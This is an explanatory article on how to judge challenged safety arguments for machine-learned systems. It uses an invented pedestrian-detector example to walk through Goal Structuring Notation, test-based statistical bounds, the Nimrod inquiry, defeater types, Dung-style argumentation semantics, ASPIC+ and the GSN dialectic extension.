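# When a safety argument for a machine-learned system has been challenged: criteria for accepting or rejecting it

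## Safety cases and the ways they can be attacked

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers also use the term "assurance case" for arguments of the same form about security or reliability; when the argument is about safety, the two terms mean the same thing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to industrial disasters, namely the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, carmakers, nuclear operators, medical device makers and armed forces now use safety cases.

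The developer or operator of a system usually writes the safety case. Its readers include customers, auditors, certification bodies, regulators and sometimes members of the public whom the system could hurt. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists the decisions that a case should inform: whether to accept the basic concept, whether to deploy, what to change, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire the system. The decision to deploy is the first that exposes outsiders to the risk on a significant scale.

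Safety cases for self-driving vehicles are becoming a legal requirement in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected to enter into force in January 2027. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must submit a safety case to show that the system presents no unreasonable risk, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Countries differ in who judges the strength of that case. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a regulator must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, whereas Canadian manufacturers certify their own compliance. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety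 cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable AI systems could also use safety cases, both to regulate themselves and to answer to governments.

Both of these uses involve learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Nobody can read the millions of fitted numbers inside an image recogniser and work out what it will do, the way an engineer can read a hand-written braking rule and work out what it does at any speed. A safety case for a learned component therefore relies heavily on tests, and much of the dispute over such a case is about how strong the evidence from those tests is.

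### A small argument as a goal structure

In an invented example, with invented figures, a carmaker wants to put a learned pedestrian detector into a self-driving car. The car may drive itself on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. These permitted conditions are its operating domain (the road-vehicle rules use the term "operational design domain"). An encounter happens whenever a pedestrian comes into the car's path, and the detector misses if it fails to register the pedestrian in time for the car to brake. The carmaker allows at most 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. Its test team ran the detector through 60,000 independent encounters, on routes and at hours the team chose, and recorded no misses.

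The carmaker could write its argument in ordinary prose, but many engineers would draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Hawkins describes as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines it. The carmaker's argument needs five kinds of element.

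| Element | What it holds | In the invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim | "The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000 within its operating domain." |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The written definition of the operating domain |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argument from the results of testing |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "The test encounters were independent of one another." |
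| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The log of the 60,000 encounters |

The top goal sits at the head of the diagram, with the strategy below it. Under the strategy come two supporting goals: that the tests put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and that the log records every miss. The log is the solution for the first of them, and a report by someone who checked the log against the video is the solution for the second. Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context to the top goal and the assumption to the strategy. (GSN has a sixth core element, the justification, in which an author explains why a goal or strategy is there at all.)

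Loops are forbidden, so a goal can never support itself. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so one false assumption near the top can undermine much of what lies below. The author draws the arrows to assert that the top goal is true if the two supporting goals are true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate.

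### The bound from 60,000 encounters without a miss

To assess the first supporting goal, let p be the unknown chance that the detector misses in any one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly miss at least once in 60,000 encounters, so the clean record is strong evidence against a miss rate that high.

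To turn this into a bound, statisticians discard every value of p under which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value left over satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, p is about 3/n. With n = 60,000, both formulas give 0.00005, or 1 miss in 20,000 encounters.

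That is half the carmaker's limit of 1 in 10,000. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would have been enough to meet the limit, and a detector whose true miss rate was exactly at the limit would have had only about a 0.25% chance of getting through 60,000 encounters without a miss. One miss would have raised the bound to about 0.000079, still inside the limit, and two would have raised it to about 0.000105, just outside.

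The "95%" describes the testing method. If a tester repeated the procedure many times, the resulting bound would fall below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% probability of meeting its limit, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the tests.

The formula also depends only on n, not on weather, light, or the clothing and behaviour of pedestrians. Some encounters are surely harder for the detector than others, so p is an average over the mixture of encounters the testers sampled, and the bound applies to that mixture. The calculation cannot establish whether the same average holds in the operating domain.

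### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

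The Review's executive summary describes serious failures in the safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire at a hot duct in the fuselage, carried both labels, and that duct ignited the fuel on XV230. The project team later rated the hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave found that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

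In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a dozen faults that the inquiry had found in military safety cases generally. Several concern paperwork: excessive length, obscure language, and documents that sit on a shelf. Another concerns reasoning. Authors argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined why its hazards might make it unsafe, and their cases became self-fulfilling prophecies. Haddon-Cave saw the same danger in GSN, where the author writes the conclusion first and then looks for support. Among other remedies, the inquiry proposed renaming the "safety case" a "risk case".

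Psychologists call the underlying habit confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, has made the same complaint. Defenders of safety cases have largely conceded the point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the standard criticisms as resting on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that there is little measurement of how well safety activities of any kind work, so the size of the problem is unknown.

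There is less agreement on how to fix this. Leveson wants certification to consist of attempts to show that the system is unsafe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group worries that this would replace a positive bias with a negative one, and prefers either a single case that presents both sides or two separate cases, as in a criminal trial. Its members add that a case that fails to support its top claim still succeeds, because its readers learn that the system is not ready. Hawkins wants authors to challenge their own argument as they build it, stopping after each layer of goals to look for significant objections. A worked example about an insulin pump initially lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Looking for objections reveals a fourth, allergic reaction to the pump's materials, which users of earlier pumps had already suffered.

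Confirmation bias explains only part of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganisation and poor supervision, and accused BAE Systems of deliberately hiding from its customer how many hazards it had left open. Hazard H73 was already on the list. A more suspicious author might have assessed it properly, but somebody also had to notice that it was still open and refuse to proceed until the engineers had dealt with it. Finding objections is a separate job from judging how an unresolved objection should affect the decision, and the people responsible for the Nimrod failed at both.

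### Attacks on the claim, the inference and the evidence

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin supplied much of the vocabulary for this in 1958. He thought logicians had paid too much attention to mathematical proof and too little to arguments in court and ordinary life, where the premises make a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. His model divides such an argument into six parts, and the carmaker's argument fits them well. The data are the 60,000 clean encounters. The claim is that the detector stays within its limit. The warrant, the reason the data bear on the claim, is that performance on a sample indicates performance in general. The backing for the warrant is statistical theory. The qualifier is "with 95% confidence". The rebuttals are exceptional circumstances in which the claim might not hold, such as rain at night.

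Toulmin's work strongly influenced the early development of GSN, but the core notation has no symbol for a rebuttal. The 2021 version of the standard added notation for challenges as an extension.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a rather broad category, which the philosopher John Pollock divided. In Pollock's stock example, you see an object that looks red and conclude that it is red. If a reliable friend tells you that the object is white, you have a reason to think your conclusion is false. If the friend instead tells you that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your ground for believing that it is red, but you gain no reason to think it isn't, because red objects look red under red light too. Pollock called the first remark a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater.

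Safety engineers have adopted the distinction and the word "defeater". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the distinction in their argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, and Hawkins uses it under the heading of "challenges". "Objection" is a plainer word that covers both. A third type comes from formal work on argumentation. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, distinguishes attacks on a conclusion, on an inference step and on a premise, the last of which is called "undermining". Each type could be raised against the invented detector.

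A rebutting objection is a reason to believe that a claim is false. Suppose that the carmaker runs a small trial on public roads and the detector misses 3 pedestrians in 5,000 encounters. That is six times the permitted rate, and a detector exactly at the limit would miss 3 or more in such a trial only about 1.4% of the time. The top goal is now rebutted, meaning that there is a counter-argument to it, but it may still be true. The carmaker may try to show that the trial took place outside the operating domain or that the safety driver miscounted.

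An undercutting objection gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without disputing the claim itself. For example, a reviewer might discover that many of the test encounters came from the same video recordings that the engineers had used to train the detector. A learned component often does better on material it was trained on than on anything new, so a clean record on those encounters is weak evidence that the detector will recognize pedestrians it has not seen before. Even if the log is accurate, the carmaker does not know whether the miss rate is acceptable.

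An undermining objection targets a premise or an item of evidence. For example, the reviewer might replay the video and find two pedestrians whom the detector missed but the test team logged as detected. The bound would then rise from 0.00005 to about 0.000105, and the first supporting goal would narrowly fail. As before, the top goal could still be true, since two misses in 60,000 is a rate of only 1 in 30,000.

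The boundary between the last two types depends partly on how the author wrote the argument. The carmaker never stated that its test encounters resembled those in the operating domain, so an objection to that resemblance attacks the inference and is undercutting. If the author had included the resemblance in the diagram as an assumption, the same objection would attack a premise and be undermining. The problem is equally serious for the carmaker either way, but a reviewer who checks only the statements in the diagram will miss it when the assumption is unstated.

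### Two objections to the pedestrian detector

Two objections of this kind come up again and again against learned components, and the detector faces both.

The first is that the test team ran no encounters in rain at night. It tested on dry days, on dry nights and in rain by day, but the operating domain also includes rainy nights, when headlights glare off the wet road and water drops blur the camera's view. Such a difference between test and deployment conditions is called distribution shift.

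The second objection is that rare situations are missing from the test set, such as someone lying in the road or a child in a carnival costume. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient test coverage among the standard sources of doubt. The team chose its own routes and hours, and nobody can say what that choice left out. If the team had instead drawn its encounters at random from the whole operating domain, rare situations would have turned up in proportion to their frequency, and the bound of 0.00005 would have covered their contribution to the average miss rate. Testers could fill a known gap such as wet nights, but no one can write a complete list of odd situations to test.

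Both objections undercut the safety argument without providing evidence that the detector has missed, or will miss, any pedestrian. The carmaker cannot answer them by pointing to its 60,000 encounters, because the objections concern encounters outside that set. Another 60,000 chosen in the same way would not help.

Requiring every objection to be resolved before a system goes into use would keep all systems out of use, including those that would save lives, because an imaginative reviewer can always think of another untested condition. A more lenient rule would let the carmaker proceed until somebody shows that the top goal is false, but for a pedestrian detector that demonstration could be a death. The Nimrod kept flying with its fatal hazard on file. What, then, must be true before the carmaker may deploy a detector whose safety argument has been attacked?

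## Formal rules for which arguments survive attack

A natural condition for accepting a challenged safety argument is that it survives the attack. Since the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers have worked out exact rules for what "survive" means, and most now build on the framework in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

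### Arguments, attacks and extensions

A framework in Dung's sense consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It does not include the arguments' content or quality. It can be drawn with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. People have to decide beforehand what counts as an argument or an attack, and every result below depends on those decisions.

The invented detector case needs three dots to begin with.

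- **S**, the safety argument: the detector stays within its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, because it missed nobody in 60,000 test encounters.
- **O**, an objection: the test team ran no encounters in rain at night, so the clean record does not support a claim about the whole operating domain.
- **R**, the carmaker's reply: a supplier has since run 30,000 encounters on a test track, at night and under sprinklers, without a miss.

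O attacks S, and R attacks O. Dung's definitions then apply to sets of arguments.

- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member. The set {S, O} fails this test.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The set {R} defends S, because R attacks O.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {R, S} is admissible. The set {S} is not, since it contains no answer to O.

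A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't conflict with each other and it contains an answer to every attack on them. There are usually several admissible sets, and the empty set is always one of them, so Dung singled out certain sets, called extensions. Each rule for picking extensions is called a "semantics".

| Extension | Condition | How many exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Admissible, and contains every argument that it defends | One or more |
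| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | Exactly one |
| Preferred | Admissible, and impossible to enlarge without losing admissibility | One or more |
| Stable | Conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside it | Possibly none |

Dung proved that every stable extension is preferred, that every preferred extension is complete, and that the grounded extension is a subset of every complete extension. When S, O and R are the only arguments, {R, S} is the only extension of each of these four kinds.

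### Finding the grounded extension

Grounded acceptance is the most cautious of these standards. It admits only unattacked arguments and those that one can defend by starting from them. For a finite framework, a reviewer can find this set, called the grounded extension, by hand, labeling each argument "in", "out" or "undecided".

1. Label "in" every argument whose attackers are all "out". On the first pass, these are the arguments with no attackers.
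2. Label "out" every argument that has at least one attacker labelled "in".
3. Repeat both steps until a pass changes nothing.
4. Label whatever is left "undecided".

On the first pass, R goes in because nothing attacks it, and O goes out because R attacks it. On the second pass, S goes in because its only attacker, O, is out. The standard term for R's effect on S is *reinstatement*.

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the same procedure as a function. Let F(E) be the set of all arguments that a set E defends. Start from the empty set and apply F over and over:

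F(∅) = {R}, F({R}) = {R, S}, F({R, S}) = {R, S}.

Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the sets in the sequence never shrink, and in a finite framework they must stop growing. The sequence settles at the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which is the grounded extension.

Now suppose a reviewer looks at the supplier's photographs and argues that floodlights lit the track, so the trial did not reproduce a dark street and its results do not fill the gap. This new argument, **N**, attacks R. Running the procedure again puts N in, R out, O in and S out. The carmaker's safety argument is now rejected, even though N does not mention the detector. In a single chain like this one, S is in when an even number of arguments follow it and out when an odd number do.

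Real reviews raise more than one objection. If the reviewer also raises the objection about rare situations, such as someone lying in the road, then S has two attackers and needs an answer to each. However many good replies there are to the objection about wet nights, S stays out as long as the other objection is unanswered. Frtús (2014), in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics*, describes the same asymmetry as a game in which two players take turns attacking each other's last move. The opponent needs to win only one line of the dispute, so the proponent has to win them all.

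As Prakken explains, these rules are about whether someone is justified in accepting a claim, not whether the claim is true. The detector could therefore be safe even if S is labelled "out".

### Why the choice of rule is irrelevant without cycles

In many reviews, all four kinds of extension give the same answer, so a reviewer can't pick one to get the result they want. Dung proved that if a framework contains no endless sequence of arguments, each attacked by the next, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020) note in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* that in a finite framework, this condition holds exactly when the attacks never form a cycle.

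Suppose the labelling procedure leaves an argument undecided. If any of its attackers were "in", it would be "out", and if all of them were "out", it would be "in". So at least one attacker is also undecided, and for the same reason that attacker has an undecided attacker, and so on. In a finite set, this chain must eventually return to an argument it has already passed, which makes a cycle. If there are no cycles, then, every argument ends up "in" or "out", and every "out" argument is attacked by an "in" argument. Every complete extension contains all the "in" arguments and cannot contain any others without a conflict, so there is only one complete extension.

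Undercutting objections tend to produce frameworks of this sort. The objection about wet nights attacks the step from the test results to the operating domain, and nothing in the test results attacks the objection in return. If a reviewer faces only such objections, and the replies are also not attacked in return by the objections they target, the reviewer can use the labels without first deciding which semantics is best.

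### When the tests and the road trial contradict each other

Cycles of attack usually arise from rebuttals. Argument **C**, based on the invented road trial, is that the detector exceeds its limit because it missed 3 pedestrians in 5,000 encounters on public roads. S and C have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. This example sets aside all other arguments for now.

S and C attack each other, so every argument has an attacker and the labelling procedure cannot start. Under grounded semantics, both arguments are undecided and the extension is empty. Under preferred semantics there are two extensions, {S} and {C}, and both are also stable. The results differ because only preferred semantics allows an argument to be its own sole defence.

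Once there can be several extensions, "accepted" becomes ambiguous. An argument is *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to every extension under the chosen semantics, and *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, S is credulously accepted and so is C, while neither is sceptically accepted. (Under complete semantics, sceptical acceptance and grounded acceptance are the same thing, since the grounded extension is itself complete and lies inside all the others.)

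Prakken thinks both attitudes have their uses. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should reason sceptically, but a software agent with two conflicting goals does well to pick one and achieve it. The decision to deploy the detector is closer to the judge's. A carmaker who relied on credulous acceptance would have to admit that the argument that the detector is too dangerous had passed the same test. Standards of proof address how much more than credulous acceptance the decision needs.

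An undecided argument can still prevent others from being accepted. In the chain about wet nights, suppose that the supplier answers N with **W**: the floodlights were off, according to the track's electricity records. The photographs suggest that the lights were on and the records suggest that they were off, so N and W rebut each other. Under grounded semantics, both are undecided. Because N attacks R, R is undecided too, and so are O and S. The disagreement about the floodlights, four steps away from the safety claim, leaves the entire case unsettled. Prakken's reader calls arguments like N "zombie arguments" because they are neither alive nor quite dead but can still affect other arguments. Under preferred semantics, there are two extensions, {W, R, S} and {N, O}, from which a reviewer can see that settling whether the lights were on would settle everything else.

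Grounded acceptance can differ even from sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. Suppose the carmaker's engineers offer two explanations for the three misses on the road. One is that the camera had slipped out of line. The other is that the camera was in line but the car had strayed outside its operating domain. These explanations contradict each other, and each, if right, would undercut C. There are again two preferred extensions, one for each explanation, and S belongs to both. A sceptical reasoner using preferred semantics would therefore accept S without knowing which explanation was right. Under grounded semantics, everything stays undecided.

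Prakken says an argument can be justified in different senses and does not call either result wrong. For a safety decision, the grounded result seems better. The preferred result relies on one of the two explanations being correct, and both could be false. The camera may have been in line and the car where it was allowed to be, and the detector may still have missed three people. The carmaker should find out what happened before it discounts the trial.

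### Building arguments from premises and rules

Dung's framework represents arguments as points with no internal structure, so a reviewer cannot use it alone to determine whether or how an objection attacks the safety argument. ASPIC+, a system that Prakken developed with Sanjay Modgil and others, adds this structure. Its user supplies premises and rules. Each premise is either an axiom, which nobody may attack, or an ordinary premise, which anybody may attack. Each rule is either strict, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the conditions are, or defeasible, meaning that the conditions create only a presumption in favor of the conclusion.

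An argument is then a tree. Any premise is already a small argument for itself. Whoever has arguments for all the conditions of a rule may apply the rule, and so obtains a larger argument for its conclusion. S could look like this:

- Ordinary premises: the detector missed nobody in 60,000 test encounters, and the encounters were independent.
- Strict rule: if both premises are true, the 95% bound on the miss rate is 0.00005. (This is the calculation from the previous section.)
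- Defeasible rule: if the bound from the tests is below the limit, then presumably the detector stays within its limit throughout the operating domain.

Each of the three types of objection attacks a different part of an argument. An undermining objection attacks an ordinary premise, for instance by showing that the log omits two misses. An undercutting objection attacks the use of the defeasible rule, as the objection about wet nights does. A rebutting objection attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, as the road trial does. Critics cannot attack the strict step directly because it is arithmetic, so to dispute the bound they have to dispute one of the premises. An attack on part of an argument also counts against everything built on that part, so the two omitted misses would damage every argument in the safety case that used the log.

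In ASPIC+, the user also supplies an ordering of arguments by strength, and a rule uses it to determine which attacks succeed. A successful attack is called a *defeat*.

- An undercutting attack always succeeds.
- A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than its target.

The defeats become the arrows in a Dung framework, and the labelling proceeds as before. In the example of S and C, if the user ranks the road trial above the tests, then C defeats S, S does not defeat C, and S is out. If the user ranks the tests higher, S is in. If neither outranks the other, both attacks succeed and the deadlock returns.

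Everything now depends on the ordering, and ASPIC+ does not say where to get it. There are general recipes for passing strength up from the ingredients. The "weakest-link" recipe compares arguments by their weakest premises and rules, and the "last-link" recipe by the defeasible rules they used last. Someone still has to rank the ingredients. Prakken observes that the criteria usually come from the subject at hand, such as the reliability of a test or the expertise of an adviser, and that people can argue about them too. The carmaker may say that its tests outrank the trial because the sample was twelve times as large. The reviewer may answer that the trial outranks the tests because it took place on real streets with pedestrians whom the carmaker had not chosen. Both are sensible, and the formalism does not decide between them. (Some researchers put numbers on strength instead, which raises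 difficulties of its own.)

The ordering doesn't apply to undercutters, because they don't support an opposing conclusion. Sharp eyesight doesn't help someone judge an object's colour under Pollock's red lamp, and the carmaker can't answer the objection about wet nights by pointing to the size of its test programme. It has to attack the objection itself, for example by showing that the tests said to be missing exist.

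The way an author writes a safety case can therefore affect whether an objection succeeds. If the resemblance between tests and streets is unstated, an objection to it undercuts the defeasible rule and always succeeds. If the author lists the resemblance as an ordinary premise and ranks it highly, the same objection becomes an undermining attack, which can fail if it is weaker than the premise. Stating assumptions openly is good practice, but an author who also controls the ranking could use it to shield them, so the reviewer ought to have a say in it.

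### Objections that defeat themselves

Some arguments attack themselves. Suppose a reviewer finds a note in the carmaker's test log warning that faulty software has corrupted the entire log. In argument **Z**, the reviewer concludes from the note that nothing in the log is reliable and that S therefore fails. But the note is part of the log, so if nothing in the log is reliable, neither is the note, and Z attacks its own premise.

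Under Dung's rules, Z can never be in, because no conflict-free set contains it. It still attacks S, and S cannot attack it back. The only admissible set is the empty one, and both arguments are undecided. *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa* (2025) uses the same two-argument pattern but concludes instead that one should accept the target, because its only challenger is irrational and that challenger's attacks should be ignored.

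One proposal for achieving this is *weak admissibility*. A conflict-free set E is weakly admissible if, once E and everything it attacks are deleted from the framework, none of E's attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set in what is left. The definition is recursive, but it terminates in a finite framework because each step applies to a smaller one. For E = {S}, deleting S leaves only Z, which attacks itself. No conflict-free set contains Z, so {S} is weakly admissible. Cogency, a rival proposal that compares positions in pairs, is somewhat stricter. As the paper's title states, all cogent extensions are weakly admissible, but some weakly admissible extensions are not cogent.

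Self-attack is the shortest cycle with an odd number of arguments, and longer odd cycles cause similar trouble. If three engineers form a ring in which each argues that the next one's measurements are unreliable, no stable extension exists and the only preferred extension is empty. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) gives self-defeating arguments and odd cycles as the main patterns that make ordinary admissibility too conservative. Dung attributed the problem to the situation being modelled rather than to a mistake in the framework. He compared it to a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next, so no pairing is stable.

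Weak admissibility loses some of its appeal when some assumptions can support others, because self-attacking assumptions are no longer harmless. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) studies such a formalism, in which a single self-attacking assumption can make even the empty set unacceptable.

One practical reason to keep the cautious rule for safety arguments is that a self-defeating objection may be a clumsy statement of a good one. Here, the reviewer can reason that if the note is true, the log is corrupt, and if it is false, the log contains a false entry. Either way, the log contains an error, and someone should investigate before relying on it. This version does not assume that the note is true, so it does not attack itself. The cautious rule would have required the carmaker to look into the note even without this restatement, whereas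 weak admissibility would have allowed it to ignore the clumsy version and deploy the detector with a suspect log. The drawback of the cautious rule is that an objection that really is nonsense leaves S undecided until somebody explains why it is nonsense and the reviewer withdraws it.

### Formal argumentation on real safety arguments

Attempts to apply these formal rules to safety date back to the 1990s, many of them at the University of Edinburgh. In a 1999 talk, Carbogim presented *A General Architecture for a Formal Argumentation Framework*, which extends a system by Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni in which an attack proves the contrary of an assumption. Carbogim added features for describing how an argument changes during a dispute, which the original lacked, and tried the result on an example from a standard safety engineering text. Carbogim's thesis, *Dynamics in Formal Argumentation*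 (2000), also examines how people revise and strengthen arguments when challenged.

David Robertson built a prototype argumentation system for a safety-related domain. He concluded in *Can Formal Argumentation Raise our Confidence in Safe Design?* that such systems are technically possible but rest on assumptions that are often not technical, whatever formal language is used. Carbogim, Robertson and Lee (2000) develop this point in *Argument-based applications to knowledge engineering*. They argue that no formal system can contain an entire safety argument, so people have to design carefully how the system fits the world outside it. Their survey, which also covers medicine, negotiation and software design, found that only a few argumentation systems had been applied to real, complex domains. Most researchers had tested theirs on simple benchmark problems.

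*Computer-assisted safety argument review* describes a dialogue game that Tangming Yuan, Tim Kelly and others at the University of York designed for reviewing safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The proposer builds the argument. The reviewer may then put forward a counter-argument, challenge an element, ask a question, comment, or demand that the proposer resolve an inconsistency between two elements. The proposer must respond to every move before ending a turn, either by defending the element or by withdrawing it. Rounds continue until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proposer gives up.

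The York software keeps the exchange orderly and records it, but it does not compute extensions and leaves the verdict to the participants. In the last round of evaluation, two safety engineers each spent about an hour with it and completed their tasks without difficulty, and two usability experts gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5. These results are encouraging about the interface but provide very little evidence on whether the method finds more flaws than an ordinary review. The participants also asked to see which other elements a withdrawal affects. The labelling procedure could supply something close to this, since it recomputes the status of every argument after a change.

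Other work examines the internal structure of the argument. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose translating arguments into predicate logic so that software can look for faulty reasoning. Gurr, in *Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems*, calls for richer representations, with tools for building and reviewing them. More recently, developers of assurance tools have begun to pass three-valued labels through a goal structure, a method similar but not identical to Dung's labelling.

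Dung-style semantics still appears to have very few published uses on real safety cases, and there is no good evidence that it leads to better decisions. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon argues that although most computer scientists associate formality with rigour, it is unclear whether formalisation would improve assurance arguments or be worth its cost. It might even do harm by reducing the number of people who can read and criticise the argument. This is a serious objection to translating entire safety cases into logic, but it has less force against the labelling procedure, which a reviewer can carry out by hand on an ordinary list of objections and replies.

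### Acceptance depends on which arguments people have raised

Grounded acceptance is easy to meet, even though it may be the most cautious standard in the theory. A safety argument that nobody has examined has no attackers, so the procedure labels it "in" on the first pass. For example, QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work on the Nimrod without reading the manufacturer's reports. They had raised no arguments against the safety case, so it was acceptable by this standard.

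A single addition can reverse a result at any time. Paulino-Passos and Toni illustrate this with a simplified legal system that predicts verdicts from past cases and presumes innocence. Its only past case is a conviction for homicide, so it predicts a conviction for a new defendant who killed in self-defence. Once the court acquits that defendant and the case is added to the record, the system predicts acquittal for the next person who kills in self-defence. The earlier reasoning was valid, but the record it used did not yet include the acquittal.

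For the same reason, the label on a safety argument cannot be permanent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that new threats and vulnerabilities can come to light after deployment, and that a safety case needs a way to incorporate them and address the most significant ones quickly. In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 similarly required people to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the life of the system.

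The labels depend on which arguments people have raised, and this also works against the carmaker. If a reviewer files a silly objection an hour before the decision, S is labelled "out" because nobody has had time to answer it. The labels are informative only after both sides have had a fair chance to respond. Even then, they don't show how much effort went into finding objections, so S gets the same "in" label whether one engineer spent an afternoon looking or three rival teams spent a year.

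## Recording challenges in a goal structure and working out their effect

A reviewer can label only the objections that somebody has written down, and engineers have no settled way of recording them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on safety arguments and related documentation and concluded that people record objections in a mostly ad hoc way, with conventions that differ between notations. Two methods do more than list comments. The dialectic extension of GSN provides symbols for objections but leaves people to judge their effect. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has rules for calculating the effect.

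### The dialectic extension of GSN

The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) added the dialectic extension in version 3 of its standard, in 2021. "Dialectic" here means testing a position by arguing against it. The group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), link the change to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Some earlier authors had marked counter-evidence with a "problem" symbol, attached to a goal in the same way as context. The working group now discourages this.

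The extension adds a dashed arrow with an open head, which shows a challenge, and a large cross, which marks an item as "defeated". A reviewer writes a counter-claim in an ordinary goal, or cites counter-evidence in an ordinary solution, and draws the arrow from it to whatever it challenges. The target can be any element of the structure or another arrow, whether that arrow shows support, context or an earlier challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the cross goes over the target.

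Suppose a reviewer of the invented detector case objects that no test covers rain at night. The reviewer records this objection as a goal. It concerns the step from the two supporting goals to the top goal. The standard treats such a step as indivisible, so the reviewer cannot challenge just one of its arrows and has to challenge a strategy that represents the whole step. The carmaker has already drawn one, "argument from the results of testing". Otherwise the reviewer would have had to add it.

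The wet nights are missing from the log of the 60,000 encounters, but the log is accurate, and the fault lies in what the argument infers from it. The working group warns that reviewers easily attack valid evidence in such cases. If the reviewer crossed out the log, every other claim that relies on it would seem to be in trouble, and the carmaker might waste time checking its recording equipment while the gap in the tests remained.

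The carmaker can reply in the same notation. It can challenge the counter-claim or anything that supports it, for example by citing the supplier's test-track trial as counter-evidence. It can also challenge the dashed arrow by arguing that the objection is true but irrelevant. If the reply succeeds, the objection and its arrow each get a cross, and the strategy loses its cross. This is reinstatement, as in Dung's frameworks, except that the crosses are drawn by hand.

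The standard is inconsistent about when a challenge takes effect. In its definitions, a counter-claim puts the target "in doubt", and the challenge is complete only once the reviewer has backed the counter-claim with evidence. In the guidance's worked example, the target is defeated as soon as the challenge appears in the diagram, and stays defeated unless somebody defeats the challenge. The working group says this example is not definitive and users may follow another process. The standard has no symbol for "in doubt", so a reader who sees a dashed arrow without a cross has to check what support the counter-claim has.

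The vocabulary has a similar problem. One part of the guidance uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" much as Pollock did, while another calls a challenge from a goal a rebuttal and a challenge from a solution undercutting, whether it attacks a claim or an inference. The working group acknowledges the mismatch and intends to resolve it in the next version.

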